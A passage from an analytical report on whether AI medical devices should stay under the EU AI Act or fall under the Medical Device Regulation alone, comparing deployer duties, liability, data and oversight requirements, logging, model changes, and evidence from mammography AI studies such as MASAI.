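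In Section B, the same body would assess the same program under the MDR alone. It could still ask for clinical evidence and software documentation, but it would lose the AI Act's specific powers over data and models. There is dispute over how far the MDR's general requirements would lead it to ask the same questions as it would under the AI Act.

Notified bodies that assess high-risk AI devices would still have to meet Article 31(4), (5), (10) and (11) of the AI Act, as the law firm Gleiss Lutz noted. Paragraph 11 requires staff who know the high-risk requirements, so notified bodies would employ people qualified to apply requirements that manufacturers did not have to meet, at least until the Commission adopted requirements of its own.

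Other parts of the device revision would reduce the checks on the stroke program whichever section devices are in. The European Commission proposed to:

- limit the review of technical documentation for most class IIb devices to one representative device per group, with further reviews only if monitoring after sale raises concerns
- abolish the five-year limit on certificates and replace recertification with periodic reviews
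- allow audits every two years where there are no safety issues, and make unannounced audits only for cause
- let the manufacturer and the notified body agree in advance on a plan for later changes to the device.

The last item could suit AI well, because the company could plan how to retrain the program and test each new version. The AI Act similarly does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider planned them and had them assessed in advance. But if the stroke program is not the representative device in its group, the notified body might never examine its documentation in detail. The manufacturer's own judgement about AI risks would then matter even more in Section B.

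### What the hospital would no longer have to do

The device regulations mostly address manufacturers, importers, distributors and notified bodies. They impose few duties on a hospital that merely uses a device it has bought. Article 26 of the AI Act fills part of that space, and nothing in the Commission's bill replaces it:

| Duty under Article 26 | What it means for the stroke program | What would remain in Section B |
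|---|---|---|
| Use the system according to its instructions | The hospital uses the program only for the types of scan and patient that the company specifies | National rules on using devices, professional standards, the purchase contract |
| Assign human oversight to competent, trained people who have authority and support | Named radiologists know the program's typical errors and may overrule it | National rules on staff qualifications and training |
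| Ensure that input data are relevant and representative, where the hospital controls them | The hospital checks that images from a new scanner suit the program | The manufacturer's instructions |
| Monitor the system, and if it presents a risk, suspend its use and inform the company and the authorities | When missed strokes increase, the hospital stops using the program and reports the problem | The hospital's general duty of care and national safety rules |
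| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the hospital controls them | The hospital can reconstruct when the program analysed a scan and what it reported | Rules on medical records, which may not cover such logs |
| Report serious incidents | The hospital informs the company first, then the authorities | National reporting duties, and the MDR's requirement that member states encourage reports from health professionals |

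The duties hospitals would still have would depend heavily on the country. In Germany, for instance, one ordinance allows only people with the necessary training or knowledge and experience to operate medical devices, and another requires professional users to report suspected serious incidents. A German radiology department would therefore keep legal duties similar to those in two rows of the table. Van Kolfschooten and her co-authors wrote in Health Action International's paper that hospitals would "lack requirements" on integration, monitoring and staff training. That claim is too sweeping for countries with rules like Germany's, but such rules generally cover all kinds of devices and don't necessarily require anyone to check whether an algorithm still works after a hospital changes scanners.

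The Commission could not easily restore these duties later. The proposed Article 5(7) would let it amend Annex I of the MDR, which sets requirements for how devices are designed and manufactured and what information is supplied with them. A delegated act could therefore require the company to tell radiologists how to supervise the program, but could not require the hospital to train them or give them time for it. Parliament and Council would have to amend the MDR again to do that. The German Medical Association sought such an amendment when it asked lawmakers to write Article 26 into the MDR.

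In their Petrie-Flom Center article, Palmieri and Nolte expected doctors to fall back on instructions for use, which typically contain little information about a model's uncertainty, its drift, or automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine too readily. They also feared that hospitals would lose the incentive to build AI literacy. This second concern is weaker since the Omnibus, because the revised Article 4 only requires deployers to support the development of staff literacy, not to guarantee a particular level. Hospitals would still have that duty for their other AI systems, such as scheduling software.

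The duties in Article 26 are also fairly general. The article does not specify hours of training, staffing levels or how far accuracy must fall before it becomes a risk. The hospital can organise oversight as it likes, provided that it implements the measures the provider has indicated. Like the high-risk requirements, Article 26 applies to devices only from August 2028. The argument in Health Action International's paper that patients need the safeguards now is therefore as much a reason to bring the date forward as to keep devices in Section A.

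### Duties that never applied to most devices

Some of the AI Act's best-known protections already do not apply to devices that are high-risk only under Article 6(1), so the move would not remove them. The main example is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which requires public bodies and private providers of public services to assess who could be affected by certain AI systems, and how, before using them. This duty covers only systems with a use listed in Annex III, so a public hospital would not have to do the assessment for the stroke program in either section.

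Three other provisions also apply only to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Deployers must tell people that such a system is helping to make decisions about them (Article 26(11)), people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions (Article 86), and providers must register their systems in a public EU database (Article 49). So even if devices stay in Section A, these provisions give patients no right to know that the stroke program has analysed their scans. Data protection law and national rules on informed consent may give them that right, and the move would not change those laws.

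The AI Act's incident reporting requirement is also narrow for devices today. Article 73(10) limits it to breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights and leaves injuries and deaths to the MDR's reporting system. If the program missed a series of strokes, the company would report them under the MDR whichever section applied. If it performed worse for one ethnic group in a way that amounted to unlawful discrimination, the company would have to file a separate report under the AI Act. Moving devices to Section B would end that requirement.

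### Liability when the program misses a stroke

Suppose the hospital replaces its CT scanner and the program becomes less accurate. It fails to flag a patient's stroke, the scan waits two hours for a radiologist, and the patient is left paralysed on one side. The patient can sue the company under the Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The patient must prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

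The move to Section B would matter most for proving a defect. Under Article 10 of the Directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breached mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the kind of harm suffered. For devices in Section A, these requirements would probably include the AI Act's rules on representative data, accuracy, human oversight and logging. A recital of the Directive gives the example of a product that lacks the legally required means to log its operation. For devices in Section B, the patient could still rely on breaches of the MDR, but the MDR has no express duty to log, so missing logs would no longer trigger the presumption by themselves.

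Logs and documentation could also provide evidence of whether the program received the scan, whether it analysed it correctly, and whether a radiologist dismissed a warning. Without them, the company can blame the new scanner and the hospital can blame the program. Article 9 of the Directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has made a plausible case, but this doesn't help if the records were never made. The AI Act's logging rules would be only a modest remedy, because the minimum retention period is six months, while a patient generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A hospital that deletes its logs after seven months may have complied with Article 26, even if the patient later sues and the logs are needed as evidence.

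An injured patient's claim would be harder to prove if the device were in Section B, but two other presumptions in the Directive would still help, because they don't depend on the AI Act. A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that it has. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This second presumption is clearly relevant to patients injured by a device that uses a neural network.

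The Directive covers manufacturers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, so claims against a hospital that only uses the program normally fall under national law on medical negligence. The patient usually has to show that the hospital fell below the required standard of care. If devices stayed in Section A, Article 26 would help to define that standard, because a court could ask whether the hospital had checked the new scanner's images, trained its radiologists and watched for missed strokes. In Section B, the court would have to derive the standard from national law, professional guidelines and expert testimony. Patients suing HOPE's members could therefore use the duties that HOPE wants to keep, although a hospital that had met them would also have a better defence.

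## Do the medical device rules already cover the risks of AI?

The medical device rules already cover many of the ways AI can injure a patient, though mostly in general terms. CPME and HOPE are right that the MDR and IVDR do not "explicitly" address risks specific to AI, and MDCG said the same in the joint guidance that the letter cites. But a law can cover a risk without naming it. Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to control a device's known and foreseeable hazards, which include a neural network missing tumours. The important question is how many of the AI Act's high-risk requirements a notified body could demand under such general clauses alone.

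### The requirements compared

The table lists six of the high-risk requirements alongside the nearest provisions of the MDR. The IVDR has close equivalents to these provisions, but requires a performance evaluation instead of a clinical evaluation.

| AI Act | What it demands | Nearest MDR provisions | What the MDR lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | Find, test for and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life | Annex I, sections 3 to 5: continuous risk management, including foreseeable misuse and use error | Fundamental rights |
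| Article 10, data | Manage training, validation and testing data, and look for and correct bias | Article 61 and Annex XIV: clinical evaluation; Annex I, section 17: verification and validation of software | Express rules on training data and discrimination |
| Article 12, logging | Build in automatic recording of events | Articles 25 and 27: traceability of devices; Article 83: surveillance after sale | An express duty to record what the software does |
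| Article 13, transparency | Make output interpretable, and state accuracy, limits and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Annex I, section 23: instructions on purpose, performance, remaining risks and training | Express mention of datasets, group results and explanations of output |
| Article 14, human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias | Annex I, section 5: reduction of use error | Automation bias and the power to override |
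| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Perform consistently and resist attacks, including attacks on the model or its training data | Annex I, sections 15, 17 and 18: accuracy, repeatability, IT security | Attacks specific to AI, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning |

The overlap is greatest in risk management. Under both laws the manufacturer has to look for risks throughout the product's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and prefer a safer design to a warning. Article 9 of the AI Act adds risks to fundamental rights. Suppose a skin cancer app can't analyse photos of dark skin and refers all those patients to a dermatologist. The app doesn't miss any cancers, so the manufacturer might see no safety problem under the MDR, but patients with dark skin don't get the quick answer others get. Under Article 9 the manufacturer would have to consider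 whether that is discrimination.

Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probability thresholds that the manufacturer set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure after seeing the results. This requirement is only partly new, because an MDR clinical evaluation plan must already specify the parameters for judging benefit and risk.

The AI Act mainly adds detail to the MDR's rules on information for users and security. A manufacturer that gives one overall accuracy figure may satisfy the MDR, whereas Article 13 of the AI Act can require it to report separately how the product performs for particular groups, such as patients over 80. On security, the MDR requires protection against unauthorised access, but someone who feeds the program a subtly altered image through the normal channel has not necessarily gained unauthorised access. A notified body could still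 treat this as a matter of information security under the MDR, but Article 15 of the AI Act explicitly covers such attacks, along with the poisoning of training data. The Omnibus treats certain products as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Device manufacturers can't use this shortcut because, as MDCG noted, the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't cover medical devices.

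The device rules cover more of AI's risks than some writers suggest. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) lists biased training data, opaque decisions, cybersecurity, privacy, fundamental rights and the need for human oversight as risks that do not fit traditional frameworks for safety and effectiveness. But the MDR has express rules on IT security. The paper's example of bias, a program that under-detects skin cancer in darker skin, leads to late treatment, which is an ordinary clinical harm. A notified body that ignored it would be applying the MDR badly. The argument that the device rules suffice is strongest here, because a duty to control all foreseeable hazards, in line with the state of the art, doesn't need rewriting for each new technology. Practice also supports it. The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to devices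 only from August 2028, so notified bodies have had to certify AI devices under device law alone.

The MDR is stricter than the AI Act in one respect. It requires clinical evidence that a device benefits patients, while the AI Act requires accuracy but no such evidence. A program could find small lung nodules accurately and still not benefit patients, if most of the nodules were harmless and led to needless biopsies. Only the MDR would make the manufacturer address that problem. This doesn't count against CPME and HOPE's request, since they wanted both laws to apply, but it shows that much of the protection comes from the MDR, which they described as not designed for such systems.

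EU lawmakers have not settled how far the two laws overlap. The Omnibus, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says in recital 37 that the high-risk requirements complement the product laws "without duplicating them". But the delegated acts due under Article 2(13) are meant to relieve manufacturers of duplicate duties, which implies that there is some duplication.

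### Data governance and bias

Article 10 governs the data from which a manufacturer builds and tests a model, while the MDR mainly governs the evidence that the finished device works. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the manufacturer must manage, among other things:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected them
- how people labelled, cleaned and combined them
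- what the data are supposed to measure
- whether there are enough suitable data, and how to fill any gaps
- possible biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

The datasets must suit the intended purpose and be "sufficiently representative", with as few errors and gaps as possible. They must also reflect the setting in which the system will operate, as far as that purpose requires. Scans from a university hospital in Paris might therefore be unsuitable for a model meant for rural general practices in Romania.

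The MDR addresses the same problem through the clinical data used to evaluate a device. MDCG explained that these data must be reliable, come from well-designed studies and represent the intended use. Someone who thinks the device rules suffice could argue that this is the better test, because patients care whether the program works for them, and a perfectly balanced training set doesn't guarantee that. A manufacturer might also train a model on data from one country and then show in a good clinical study that it works just as well in ten others.

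The weakness of this argument is that a good overall result can hide a poor result for one group. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people with a disease, 900 might come from a majority group and 100 from a minority. If the program detects 95% of cases in the majority and 70% in the minority, it detects 92.5% overall, which may look acceptable. The MDR requires the manufacturer to specify its target groups and show an acceptable balance of benefit and risk, but it does not expressly require a separate result for each group. Article 10 of the AI Act requires the manufacturer to examine the data for bias before the product is finished.

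MDCG narrowed the gap with guidance saying that training data must represent the intended patient population in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, location and medical condition. The guidance cites the MDR's and IVDR's rules on technical documentation and product verification, but those rules don't mention training data. A notified body may well ask for this information under the MDR, and many manufacturers would supply it. If a manufacturer refused, the notified body would be relying on a non-binding interpretation of a general provision, whereas under Article 10 of the AI Act it can cite a legal requirement.

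However, CPME and HOPE overstated what Article 10 requires. It does not require manufacturers to train only on validated health care data, although that may be good practice. They may use general data that are relevant and meet the other conditions. The AI Act also makes training data less open than the letter suggests. Hospitals get information about datasets through the instructions for use only where appropriate, and the full technical documentation goes to notified bodies and authorities. Doctors and patients have no general right to see it.

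Until there are standards for data and bias, two notified bodies can judge the same dataset differently even under Article 10, because it does not define "sufficiently representative" by a number or a method. CPME and HOPE expected that problem if the AI Act did not apply, so this weakens their letter's argument about consistency. A committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is working on the standards, but the European Union gave the late arrival of AI standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk requirements.

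### Human oversight and automation bias

Under Article 14, a manufacturer has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build the safeguards into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that the people in charge can, as appropriate and proportionate:

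1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
2. remain aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or override its output
5. interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

The MDR has no article on human oversight, but it requires manufacturers to reduce use errors as far as possible, taking into account users' knowledge and training. They must first try to design the risk out, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on warnings. The MDCG accepted that human oversight can count as one of these risk controls. A notified body could therefore insist under the MDR alone that a program show how uncertain its results are, or that a doctor confirm a result before it enters the patient's record.

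The medical device rules cover automation bias less clearly. A doctor who operates a device correctly but accepts its wrong diagnosis has used it as the manufacturer intended. A notified body could still treat over-reliance as a foreseeable hazard, but it would have to justify that itself. Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance, especially on systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as most diagnostic software does.

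Article 14's requirement on automation bias is rather modest. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) described it as a duty on the provider to enable awareness of the bias. A doctor can be aware of the bias and still give in to it at the end of a night shift. A manufacturer might meet the literal requirement with a paragraph in the manual and a training video, although the wider duty to make oversight effective may require more, such as hiding the program's answer until the doctor has recorded a first opinion.

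The AI Act gives notified bodies the task of evaluating human oversight, as CPME and HOPE wanted, but so far it gives them no agreed way to do it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) concluded that it remains difficult to define when oversight is "effective", when overseers recognise automation bias, and when they understand a system's limits well enough. The paper also cited research that found human oversight requirements particularly hard to turn into tests.

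More human control is not always safer. MDCG warned that the software in a highly autonomous surgical system should not let a person intervene in critical parts of an operation if that would leave the patient at risk. Article 14 of the AI Act allows this, because it requires oversight to suit the system's autonomy and context, and any stop function to bring the system to a safe state. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose, Chakraborty and Setty's example of a system that acts without human intervention, raises a similar problem because nobody can approve every dose. Oversight therefore has to consist of measures such as dose limits, alarms and a switch to manual control. The MDR's risk management rules could already require all of these.

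These cases also bear on the "primacy" of the MDR and IVDR that CPME and HOPE wanted to preserve. Chakraborty and Setty called the MDR more specific than the AI Act, and the more specific law usually prevails in a conflict. MDCG instead said the laws apply simultaneously and complement each other. On that view, a manufacturer can't cite the MDR to avoid Article 14 and has to find a form of oversight that satisfies both laws.

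### Logging

Logging is the clearest gap in device law. Article 12 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires every high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the manufacturer's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in use.

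In the MDR, traceability instead means being able to find out which product and version someone supplied. Every device has a unique device identifier, a code that hospitals and authorities can use to look this up. The identifier can show that a hospital had version 3.2 of a program on the night a patient was admitted, while a log can show that this version received the patient's scan at 02:14 and returned no finding at 02:16.

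The MDR requires manufacturers to actively and systematically gather and analyse data on a device's performance for as long as it is in use. Its definition of an incident includes any deterioration in performance, which covers performance drift. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, as well as any statistically significant increase in less serious ones that could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A company whose software analyses thousands of scans a month would probably need logs to do this well. But the MDR lets manufacturers choose their method, and a manufacturer that relied on customer complaints might learn of a slow decline very late.

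Article 12 is also quite open about what logs must contain. It sets a minimum for certain biometric identification systems, but for medical devices it only requires records appropriate to the intended purpose. MDCG expected logs to help manufacturers detect bias that they had missed before sale. A record of scans and results would not be enough for that, because someone would have to link the results to the patients' final diagnoses and to the groups the patients belong to.

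*Interaction* between people and software is harder still to record. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI share. Many serious failures arise from unclear roles, careless delegation or nominal oversight. In the hospital example, the log might show that the program gave a warning, but not whether anyone saw it or whether the night doctor thought the radiologist was dealing with it. An incomplete record is still more useful to an investigator than none, and the MDR does not expressly guarantee a record.

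### When a model changes after certification

CPME and HOPE described AI as "adaptive", but a manufacturer can lock a model so that it changes only with a new software version. Device law has long covered new versions. If a device has its own certificate for its technical documentation, as class III devices normally do, Annex IX of the MDR requires the manufacturer to get the notified body's approval for any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For most class IIa and IIb devices, the manufacturer must inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to its quality system or range of devices. The MDR also requires a new device identifier when a new or modified algorithm changes the performance, safety or intended use of software.

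The AI Act has its own test. Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider had not planned in the initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Recital 128, which ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes* reproduces, is stricter than the definition in one respect, since it refers to changes that "may" affect compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. Applied to the stroke program discussed earlier, and assuming that it is in class III, the two tests come out as follows:

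| Event | MDR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company corrects a spelling mistake on the screen | No new approval | No new assessment |
| The company retrains the model on new scans without a plan | Approval if safety or performance could be affected | New assessment if compliance is affected |
| The company retrains the model under a plan assessed at certification | No new approval, as MDCG reads the law | No new assessment |
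| The company extends the program to brain haemorrhages | Approval of the change | New assessment |
| The hospital replaces its scanner and the software stays the same | No new approval, but surveillance continues | No new assessment, but monitoring continues |

The tests often lead to the same result, but they are legally separate. MDCG called substantial modification an "autonomous concept" of the AI Act and postponed guidance on how it applies to devices until the Commission has issued general guidelines. A company could therefore need approval under one law and not the other. CPME's (2026) proposal to exempt low-risk software updates from reassessment would widen the difference, because it would amend the MDR and leave Article 43(4) of the AI Act unchanged.

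The AI Act offers manufacturers the most for changes they plan in advance. Under Article 43(4), if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined at the outset and described in the technical documentation are not a substantial modification. For example, a company might specify that its program may adjust its alarm threshold within set limits, that an automatic test must follow each adjustment, and that the program returns to the old setting if the test fails. The notified body would assess the plan once, and the company would not need a new assessment for each adjustment.

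Article 43(4) explicitly covers only systems that keep learning, which the recital describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. A locked model that engineers retrain every year does not clearly fit that description. It should still get the same treatment, because the Act's definition of substantial modification excludes planned changes in general. The wording leaves some doubt, however, which the Commission's guidelines could remove.

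The MDR currently has no such provision. The MDCG has advised that a change planned under the AI Act should not count as a change to the certified device under Annex IX of the MDR either. This is convenient for manufacturers, but it is odd for an exemption in one law to relax an approval rule in another without an amendment. If devices moved to Section B, the advice would lose its basis, because Article 43 of the AI Act would no longer apply. Manufacturers would then have to rely on the provision for agreed change plans in the Commission's bill to revise the device rules. That provision would fill a gap in device law whichever section devices are in.

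Neither law requires a new assessment when the model stays the same but its surroundings change, as in the last row of the table, even though performance often drifts for this reason. CPME and HOPE named loss of performance among the risks that the device rules do not explicitly address, but certification under the AI Act can't detect it either. It has to be detected through monitoring, where the AI Act mainly adds logs, a duty to look at interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and the deployer duties described earlier.

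### The letter's statements about technology and law

Some of the letter's supporting statements are less reliable than its main claim. CPME and HOPE wrote that tools such as large language models "can be constantly trained, tuned and influenced by ...". Developers can keep training and tuning a model, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. But a prompt does not train the model, because it is part of the input and influences the answer without changing the parameters. Earlier prompts therefore don't affect the next doctor's session unless the product stores those conversations or the developer later uses them for training.

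To certify a device, a notified body can assess a fixed model with fixed built-in instructions and test it on many differently worded questions. If the manufacturer rewrites those instructions, the device's behaviour may change considerably without retraining, so the rewrite should count as a change to the product. Certification is harder when a device runs on another company's language model, which that company may update at any time. The MDR requires manufacturers to control their suppliers, and the AI Act requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the manufacturer needs.

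The letter contrasts AI with the "deterministic and reproducible" production of drugs and devices, but this compares how a product behaves with how a factory makes one. Copying software is more reproducible than physical production, which always varies a little, so factories use tolerances and test batches. Conventional devices also vary in use. For example, two blood pressure readings taken a minute apart seldom match exactly.

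AI can be predictable. A locked image classifier normally gives the same result for the same scan, apart from tiny numerical differences between computers. Its results can be repeatable even if it is wrong about every image from a new scanner. Many generative models do give varying answers, because they choose each word partly at random. Developers can reduce this variation but may not eliminate it. CPME and HOPE were right that this variation is awkward for device law, but Section 17.1 of Annex I to the MDR already requires software to be designed for "repeatability, reliability and performance" in line with its intended use. The AI Act is arguably less strict about answers that vary within acceptable limits, because it uses probability thresholds.

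The letter also wrongly cites Article 8(2) as the reason the same notified bodies would assess devices and high-risk AI. That provision is about combining procedures and documents, and CPME itself described it as a simplification rule eleven days after the letter. Under Article 43(3), the relevant provision, manufacturers follow the device procedure, and the notified bodies for devices have the power to check the high-risk requirements as part of it.

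CPME and HOPE's conclusion is right, with conditions. Notified bodies must meet the parts of Article 31 mentioned earlier. The amended Article 43(3) also requires them to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the Act's requirements start to apply to devices. A manufacturer whose notified body doesn't apply or isn't designated would have to find another one.

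Using the device procedure has a drawback that the letter does not mention. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's national accreditation body but wrote in their own names, argued that because the AI Act relies on other product laws, its risk classification takes too little account of risks specific to AI. They also questioned whether several of the procedures borrowed from those laws are suitable for assessing AI. One consequence for devices appears in the joint guidance, where MDCG confirmed that the sampling rules of the MDR and IVDR also apply to the AI documentation. Even in Section A, a notified body may therefore certify a class IIa program without having examined its training data.

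The letter's weakest claim is that the MDR and IVDR do not address agents and machine-to-machine communication. The MDR's definition of interoperability includes the ability of devices and software to exchange information and communicate, and the regulation requires devices that work together to do so reliably and safely. It also covers harmful interactions between software and its IT environment. The AI Act adds a requirement that monitoring after sale include interaction with other AI systems where relevant. This would give a manufacturer a clearer duty to look for errors that arise when one program's wrong measurement becomes another program's input.

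The AI Act did not mention AI agents when the letter appeared. Its rules on oversight and robustness are clearly useful for software that acts on its own, which supports the letter's point about the Act's general design. The European Union introduced the term "Agentic AI" in July 2026, in a list of codes that show which technologies a notified body is competent to assess, but the code creates no safety requirement for agents.

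The AI Act only partly covers automated retrieval, the third technology under that heading in the letter. A program that looks up treatment guidelines before it answers can give different advice when someone updates the guidelines, even though the model has not changed. Article 10 applies to training, validation and testing data, but documents that the program consults in daily use are more naturally input data. The Act's rules on accuracy and robustness still apply, as does the MDR's requirement that the device perform as intended, but neither law specifically requires the manufacturer to check the quality of a document collection.

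All of this concerns AI with a medical intended purpose. A general chatbot that its developer offers for everyday questions and writing is not a medical device, even if a doctor asks it about a drug dose, and moving devices to Section B would not change that. Software also does not automatically become high-risk because professionals use it in a hospital. Chakraborty and Setty classified a medical scribe as high-risk if it affects how people interpret or prioritise clinical information, although it is not currently a device. That classification is doubtful, because Annex III lists specific uses such as emergency triage and has no general entry for clinical software. If the manufacturer intends the scribe to inform diagnosis or treatment, it is more natural to conclude that the scribe has become a medical device and needs certification as one.

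## What do studies show about AI medical devices in use?

The strongest evidence that an AI medical device can help patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual. In the other group, an AI program gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

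In a trial of mammography screening, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without AI, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

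That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI was at most 20% worse, and they narrowly succeeded. In a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), they acknowledged that the trial was not designed to show that AI is better on this measure. The evidence is firmer on sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% with standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

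These results come from radiologists and software working together, with at least one radiologist reading every mammogram. They are therefore as relevant to Article 14 of the AI Act (human oversight) as to Article 15 (accuracy). A hospital that let the software clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist could not rely on this trial.

The trial's results also don't automatically apply to later versions of the software. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026), compared two versions of a CE-marked model. The newer one gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the figure stayed at about 45%. Under CPME's proposed exemption for low-risk updates, somebody would have to measure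 performance on both kinds of cancer to know whether an update like this one qualified.

### How much evidence most products have

Few products have been through a trial like MASAI. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 CE-marked AI products from 90 companies. By March 2023, 66% of the products had at least one paper, compared with 36% of the 100 products in an earlier review of the market in 2020. But only 31% had a paper on anything beyond technical performance and diagnostic accuracy, such as whether the product improved radiologists' diagnoses, changed treatment, helped patients or saved money. Of the 421 papers they added to that review, 45% were independent of the manufacturer, 16% were prospective, and about 10% used data from more than one country.

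A product without a published paper may still have good evidence behind it. The MDR requires clinical evidence from every manufacturer, but the public can't see it. The review therefore measures what a hospital can find out before it buys a product, which may be much less than the notified body knew. The AI Act would only partly improve this. Article 13 would require the instructions for use to state the product's accuracy, but the studies behind that figure could remain confidential. The review is also out of date in one important respect, because its coverage ends before the first MASAI results.

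The figures from the United States look worse. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) examined the AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% of them could be linked to registered prospective trials (HealthDay, 2026). However, most AI devices in the United States go through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical study. The number of US devices tested on patient outcomes is therefore a poor guide to what European notified bodies see.

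*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) found clinical performance studies for half of the devices it examined. Fewer than a third of those studies gave data by sex, and only a quarter covered age subgroups. If European manufacturers report as little as American ones, Articles 10 and 13 of the AI Act would give notified bodies firmer grounds than the MDR does to ask for results by sex and age.

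### Different machines, places and patients

A Swiss study shows how far accuracy can depend on equipment. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a CE-marked program on 22,673 mammograms from a screening programme that used three makes of machine. The program gives each mammogram a score from 0 to 100. The researchers first flagged every mammogram that scored 23 or more, the best single threshold for the whole set, and then worked out the best threshold for each machine:

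| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the study | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Cancers flagged at the common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for this machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Cancers flagged at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |

At the common threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. With a threshold chosen for Philips images, it still missed eight. The images were probably not the cause of the misses, because radiologists working without AI had found 33 of the 35 cancers. An executive of iCAD, the manufacturer, said the company had trained the program mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but iCAD has published no details of the training data.

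The numbers of cancers are small. With one threshold for all machines, the confidence intervals for Siemens and Philips narrowly avoid overlapping, but with a separate threshold for each machine, all three intervals overlap. The study also simulated the program deciding alone, whereas iCAD intends it to assist radiologists, who might have spotted the cancers it missed. Still, the finding is close to the problem that Article 10 of the AI Act addresses by requiring data that reflect the setting of use. A notified body could ask how many Philips images the company had used, and the company could respond by adding more or by excluding that machine from the intended purpose.

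Accuracy can also change after a hospital has installed a program. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review of published studies, describes a regional programme in the United Kingdom where using the manufacturer's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines, the rate roughly tripled, although nobody had changed the AI. Neither law requires a new assessment in such a case, so patients depend on monitoring. Too many recalls are easy to notice, but if an upgrade had lowered the scores, the program would have missed cancers, and it might have taken years for anyone to find out.

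*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a larger British study, tested a system made by Google, where several of the researchers work. The researchers first used old mammograms from 115,973 women and followed the women's outcomes over 39 months. The AI found 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed in that time, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. It correctly cleared 94.3% of women without cancer, slightly below the radiologist's 95.2%.

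The researchers then ran the system at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its threshold with data from 2016, and by 2023 the system was far too sensitive. At one of the two screening services, it would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first radiologist, and at the other, 12.3% compared with 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the threshold, which lowered the AI's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. The system could still rank mammograms by risk as well as before, so the problem was its threshold.

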